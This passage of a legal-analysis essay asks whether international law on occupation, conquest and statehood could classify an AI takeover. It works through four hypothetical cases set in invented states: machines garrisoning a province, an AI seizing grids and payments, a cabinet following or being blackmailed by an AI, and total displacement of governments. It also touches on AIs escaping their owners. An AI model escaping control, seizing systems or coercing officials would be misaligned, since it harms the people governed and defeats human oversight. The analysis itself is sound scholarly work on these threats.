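If Belmark's army runs its garrison in Tarn with an AI, Belmark is the occupier. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, international law is "technologically neutral", meaning the same rules apply whatever tools a state uses. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian work, notes that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that involve AI. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military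 AI can make it hard to hold individuals responsible but raises no unique issues about state responsibility.

Some writers are less sure that a state is responsible for everything its AI does. Antunes, in *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security?*, distinguishes having the means to act from being free to choose how to use them. The Nicaraguan contras depended on American weapons but chose their own targets, so the ICJ did not treat their abuses as acts of the United States. A military AI, by contrast, can fight without further orders but only in the ways its developers programmed. Those developers usually work for private companies, so it may be hard to attribute their choices to the state.

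This argument fits the narrow targeting software of a few years ago better than agents that can take on many kinds of tasks. It also matters little for occupation, which depends on whether Belmark's forces hold Tarn. Antunes accepts that if a state formally makes an AI part of its armed forces, the AI's conduct counts as the state's.

An armed group that uses an AI is also fairly easy to classify. Lewis (2022) explains in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War* that lawyers usually classify a war by its parties. If Aravian rebels let an AI plan their offensives and run their checkpoints, the rebels are still the party to the war. Tarn would be under occupation only if a foreign state controlled the rebels.

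### An AI that acts for nobody

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone years later, a court may find no one to hold responsible.

An AI might also escape from a company that is still in business. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law AI systems have neither rights nor duties and belong to the companies that create them. An escaped AI would therefore still have a legal owner. But international law does not directly bind companies, as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, points out. So the company would not become an occupier merely because its software had seized a province.

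*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the questions a court must answer about any act by an AI agent, beginning with which legal person the agent acts for. That first question may have no answer if the AI has no owner or has escaped its owner's control, and the law of war has no obvious substitute for it.

#### No state behind it

When a private body conquered territory in the past, lawyers looked for a state that had authorised it. In the 1928 arbitration over ownership of the Pacific island of Palmas, the arbitrator Max Huber treated the Dutch East India Company's acts of colonisation as acts of the Netherlands. He noted that states had given these companies public powers to acquire and govern colonies. No state has given such powers to an AI that has no owner.

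An AI that held Tarn might instead declare it a new state with itself as the government. The Montevideo criteria require a government but do not specify that it must consist of people. But other states would have at least as much reason to refuse recognition as they had with Rhodesia, because the right of self-determination belongs to the people of Tarn.

#### No accepted legal personality

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, concludes that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, as they do with companies, but that none has to and, for now, none should. A company's decisions can be traced to human beings, whereas an AI "person" that owned nothing could let its makers avoid blame. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending legal personality.

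Legal personality under national law would not make an AI a possible occupier. A company can own land and sign contracts, but it cannot be a belligerent power under the Hague Regulations. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan on a difference between AI agents and existing non-human legal persons, which is that an AI agent may have no human officeholder who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through such officeholders for two thousand years.

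Lewis makes a similar argument about the law of war. States obey that law through people such as commanders and legal advisers, and the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons. Courts have often enforced an occupier's duties by trying its officers after a war, as they did with Wilhelm List, but an ownerless AI has no officers to try.

Some proposals would fill part of the gap. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, suggests making AI agents "legal actors" that have legal duties even if they have no rights. Leibo and colleagues point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship, hear a claim against the ship itself and order its sale if the owners do not appear. A court could similarly seize an AI's money or software. That would be useful against an AI that the police can reach, but much less useful against one whose machines have taken control of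 the area from the police.

#### No clear place among armed groups

*Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* quotes the ICTY's definition of armed conflict, which covers fighting between governments and "organized armed groups". An AI directing thousands of machines would show several of the usual signs of organisation, including central command, a supply of weapons and perhaps the ability to negotiate a ceasefire.

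The group's membership is less clear. According to *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability, AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. It adds that what looks like one agent is often many instances running on several models. Ten thousand copies could count as a group, a single fighter or one fighter's equipment. If human followers carried out the AI's orders, they could form an armed group in the ordinary sense, and the law would bind them. Without such followers, a court would have to read "armed group" more broadly. It might well do so, because otherwise the law of war would not apply to the fighting.

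States would still have some duties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about building AI agents that refuse to break chosen treaties, describes a "responsibility gap" that arises when an AI is not a legal person and its conduct is not attributable to any state. Even then, states must exercise due diligence to protect other states' rights from harmful activity on their territory. If the AI's servers were in Belmark and Belmark knowingly left them running, it might have broken this duty. But failing to stop an AI is different from controlling it, so Belmark would not be the occupier of Tarn.

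### Four imagined cases

In each of the following cases, the AI is assumed to act for no state, group or company. No court has decided such a case, so the results in the table are inferences from the rules for states and armed groups.

| Case | Old authority displaced? | AI able to govern? | Occupation under present law? | Title and statehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines garrison Tarn | Yes, in Tarn | Yes, where the machines can enforce orders | No, because no state's army is there | Aravia keeps title and remains a state |
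| An AI holds Aravia's power, communications and payments remotely | In part | Only if officials begin to obey it | No, because there are no forces on the ground and no state behind the AI | Aravia keeps title and remains a state |
| Aravia's cabinet follows an AI's directions | Not visibly | Yes, if the cabinet cannot refuse | No, because there is no hostile army | Aravia keeps title, and the cabinet can still bind it |
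| An AI displaces every government | Yes, everywhere | Yes | No, because no state is the occupier | States probably continue on paper, and the AI gains no title |

#### Machines garrison a region

Armed machines directed by an AI drive Aravia's police and officials out of Tarn. The machines announce a curfew, detain people who break it and guard the food depots. These facts closely resemble those of an ordinary occupation. Aravia has not consented, its officials can no longer work in Tarn, and the AI can govern there in their place.

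The AI fails only Ferraro's requirement that the forces belong to a state. If Belmark sent the same machines, a court would have little reason to deny that Belmark was occupying Tarn. If no state sent them, the residents are in the same danger but have no occupier to bring a claim to.

A lawyer might argue that the "hostile army" in Article 42 of the Hague Regulations could include machines that belong to no state. Article 1 makes this difficult, because it extends the laws of war beyond regular armies to militias only if they are commanded by a person responsible for their subordinates. Antunes thinks that a machine could easily display an emblem and carry its weapons openly, but that a human commander may not really control its choices. In a takeover by an AI, the machines would have no human commander.

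The AI would not gain title either. Conquest formerly gave title only in a war between states, and present law gives none to anyone who takes land by force. One sentence of the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 refers to acquisition by "another State", but the next forbids recognition of forcible acquisitions without specifying who made them. Other governments could therefore continue to treat Tarn as Aravian while accepting its residents' birth certificates.

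Aravia's own duties are less clear. The European Court of Human Rights reduces a state's duties where foreign forces or separatists control part of its territory, and an AI is neither. Read literally, the exception would not apply, and Aravia would keep all its duties to the people of Tarn. A court would probably extend the exception to an AI, because Aravia would be as unable to run Tarn's schools as it would be if Belmark's army held the province.

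#### An AI holds power, communications and payments

In the second case, an AI has locked Aravia's engineers and bank staff out of the systems that run the electricity grid, the telephone network and payments. It has no machines on the ground. Aravia's ministers and police are still in their offices, but they cannot telephone each other or pay anyone.

This would probably not be an occupation even if Belmark had done it, since Belmark would never have had forces on the ground.

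Whether the AI governs Aravia in practice depends on how it uses the systems. If it only shuts them down, it has disabled part of the government without replacing it. If it pays wages only to officials who follow its instructions, and most of them comply, it has begun to govern without using soldiers. A teacher who changes the syllabus to get paid, for example, is obeying the AI's order.

The AI's hold would still be less secure than a garrison's, because Aravia could print cash, issue ration cards, run parts of the grid by hand and cut the cables to any servers it could find. How long this took would matter more than how many systems the AI held. A government can probably survive a week without electronic payments, but after two years without them all its officials might have left.

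#### A government stays in office but follows an AI

Governments have already begun to use AI to draft laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) reports that a Brazilian city did so in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly has similar plans. Officials can still reject a draft that an AI has prepared. Suppose that Aravia's cabinet goes further and, for several years, adopts every budget, appointment and treaty that an AI proposes.

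Legally, Aravia has the same government as before. The cabinet controls the country, other states receive its ambassadors, and its signature binds Aravia. The law on puppet governments offers little help because it requires a foreign state to be in control.

One can still ask what would happen if the cabinet refused an important proposal. If ministers can reject the AI's budget and pass their own, the AI is an adviser. If the finance ministry no longer has anyone who can write a budget, the cabinet depends on the AI but still gives its own orders. If the AI can overrule ministers or punish them for refusing, their position is much like that of Emil Hácha's cabinet in Prague. But ministers who find every proposal convincing never refuse one, so an outsider could watch them for years without learning which description is right.

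The courts might not be able to tell whether the cabinet is independent either. Kolt warns that the AI agents that draft legislation and those that help judges may run on the same model and share its values and errors. Judges hearing a challenge to the cabinet's independence could then be relying on the AI whose influence they were asked to assess.

Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a state's consent to a treaty if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative, and it does not specify who must do the coercing. If an AI blackmailed Aravia's foreign minister into signing a treaty with Belmark, Aravia could argue that its consent was void even though no state had made the threat. If the AI had merely persuaded the minister, the treaty would probably stand.

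#### Every government displaced

In the last case, an AI's machines hold every capital, no army is still fighting, and no government has escaped into exile. On the facts, this is the most complete of the four takeovers, but the legal tests are least useful here.

Debellatio required that no ally was still fighting for the defeated state. Poland did not meet this condition in 1940 because Britain was still fighting for it. If an AI defeated every state, no such ally could remain, so the condition would not need a separate test.

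Non-recognition fails for the same reason. It helped the Baltic states and Kuwait only because some governments were outside the conqueror's control. In this case, nobody could withhold recognition, freeze assets or keep a seat at the United Nations for an ousted government. Salib and Goldstein find a similar problem with a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy one another, because if one side broke it, "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue".

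Under the modern presumption that defeated states continue, all the world's states would still exist after a takeover by an AI, but none would be able to act. The continued existence of the German Reich after 1945 was easier to believe, because working courts and foreign creditors had reasons to treat it as a continuing state.

Under the older law, total defeat by an AI would have ended every state, but only another state could acquire title by conquest. The land would therefore have had no sovereign, a gap that Oppenheim had tried to exclude.

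The view that sovereignty belongs to the people fits this case better. On that view, the inhabitants keep their title for as long as they survive, whether or not they have a government to represent them. They would have nowhere to bring a claim, but their title would matter if they later regained control and had to decide whether to restore the old states or found new ones.

Justice Haynes's question from Grenada, whether people accept their new rulers or merely fear them, also remains partly useful, because the answer does not depend on what foreign states think. However, the question can be used as a test only if somebody is still free to answer it honestly.

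Chesterman suggests that the question of legal personality may eventually reverse, from whether humans recognise AI systems as legal persons to "whether they will recognize us". If an AI had displaced every government, people's rights would in practice depend on which rules it kept.

### What the tests can still measure

Apart from requiring a state's army, the occupation test relies on facts that one could also check about an AI. The most useful is whether the AI can govern in place of the old authorities. As with an army, ability alone should not be enough. An AI that could defeat Aravia's army but has not tried has not taken over the country. Neither has an AI that crashes the electricity grid and leaves, however much damage it does.

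Showing that the old authority has been displaced takes separate evidence. One could check whether Aravia's interior minister can still dismiss a police chief, or the tax office can still collect a tax that the AI opposes. Aravia could lose these powers without the AI gaining them, for example during a long payments failure.

Ferraro's rule about significant combat operations needs some adapting for software, because the effort of breaking back into a system would have to count as well as any shooting. If engineers regain a power station and the AI locks them out again the same afternoon, its control has barely been interrupted. If they keep the station running for a month despite repeated attacks, people control that station again, even if the AI holds the rest of the grid.

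Lawyers also decide place by place whether an occupation exists, and it would be sensible to do the same for a takeover by an AI. "An AI has taken over Aravia" could mean that machines hold one province or the whole country. An AI acting through networks might control payments everywhere, the railways only in the north, and no courts. Robert Kolb's method of assessing each activity separately would describe this better than a map.

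In a partial takeover, the behaviour of other states would be useful evidence of who was in control. If neighbouring governments began negotiating electricity supplies with the AI, that would suggest Aravia's energy ministry could no longer deliver them. A refusal on principle to deal with the AI would be much weaker evidence, as Taft reasoned about the refusals to recognise Tinoco's government.

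### Objections to using the tests

The threshold for occupation is low because the law of occupation is meant to protect residents quickly. A village can be occupied for only a few days, so occupation is weak evidence that a takeover will last. The old rule of conquest was stricter, but it was hard to apply reliably at the time, as the cases of Ethiopia and the Transvaal showed.

The low threshold may be an advantage when the test is applied to an AI, because a government needs to know that it has lost a province or a payment system while it can still respond. If only a permanent takeover could meet the test, the government would find out too late.

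A related objection is that an AI might ignore the duties that a finding of occupation is meant to assign. There are good reasons to doubt that these duties would restrain an AI, but the facts used to make the finding can still describe what it controls. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with sanctions would deter them very little, because an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it. Kolt adds that it may be impossible in practice to disable an AI more capable than humans. The agents proposed in *Treaty-Following AI* would obey a treaty by design, but an AI that reliably obeyed the UN Charter would presumably not have seized Tarn.

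The tests also depend on control of territory, which an AI may not need. It could run copies in thirty countries and decide who gets paid in all of them without controlling any territory, and the law of occupation would not apply in any of them. This gap is serious in the short term but matters less for a lasting takeover, because the servers and power stations the AI runs on are in some state's territory. As long as that state's police can enter the buildings, they can disconnect the machines, though they would have to find every copy.

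Hidden control is the most difficult problem. The British manual and the *Naletilić* guidelines rely on visible changes, such as a surrender or a temporary administration, and Aravia's obedient cabinet would show none of them. Hidden control is hard to prove even when people exercise it, as the long delay over Donetsk showed, but the Dutch court in that case could use intercepted telephone calls. An AI that worked by persuasion might give no orders to intercept. A cabinet worried about hidden control could deliberately reject an important proposal and see whether it could carry out its own decision.

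### Comparison with definitions of loss of control

Writers on AI safety usually discuss these dangers as "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, surveyed definitions of the term and found no agreement on its meaning. One major difference is whether humans must be unable to regain control. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, describes AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report has a similar requirement. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The definition in a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes an AI that operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

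Most of these definitions concern whether humans control the AI, while occupation concerns who controls a territory. An escaped AI that ran unobtrusively on rented servers could meet the Singapore definition without holding any territory. If an AI garrisoned Tarn on Belmark's orders, Tarn would be under occupation, but Belmark would still control the AI.

Occupation also has no requirement like "no clear path". It ends when any of Ferraro's conditions fails, and it can exist while a relief army is on the way. The Singapore wording is closer to the old rule that a conquest had to be firm, and it has a similar weakness. In 1950 few people could have described a clear path to Baltic independence, yet all three countries regained it in 1991. If the phrase refers only to what people can see at the time, the definition is usable, but a takeover that met it could still turn out to be temporary.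 Stix and colleagues read such definitions as implying that recovery may be impossible or extremely difficult, which is a stronger claim.

Their own solution is to divide loss of control into degrees. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for severity and one for persistence, using economic impact as a rough measure of both. This produced three categories:

- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
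- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The garrison in Tarn and the seizure of Aravia's networks would probably both count as bounded. The other two cases fit less well. An AI that permanently displaced every government but left people alive would have done something worse than the bounded category describes, but short of extinction. A cabinet that followed an AI might preside over a growing economy, so a measure based on economic damage could miss it. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain. The legal tests are more informative about both cases because they concern who governs, regardless of economic damage.

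*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that writers on the subject often discuss losing control without first defining control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which has four requirements. People must be able to choose and change their goals. They need a working cycle of observing events, making decisions and acting on them. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call "requisite variety". Finally, the parts of the system they rely on must have sufficiently compatible goals.

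This definition identifies hidden control better than any of the legal tests. Applying it to Aravia's cabinet would mean asking whether ministers could still adopt a goal that the AI had not proposed, and achieve it. The definition also covers the seizure of Aravia's networks, because Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. A ministry that cannot pay pensions has lost control in this sense, even if the AI gives nobody any orders.

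The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time and can result from AI far below superintelligence. A hurricane or a general strike could also stop a government from achieving its goals, and nobody would call either a takeover. Their definition helps identify what people can no longer do, but the occupation test is better for establishing whether a new authority has replaced the old one.

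Chin and colleagues partly deal with this breadth by treating control as something people have at different levels. People can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. Aravia could lose its payment system and still command its army, or lose Tarn and still hold elections everywhere else. A takeover of the whole country would have to reach the level at which Aravians decide who governs them.
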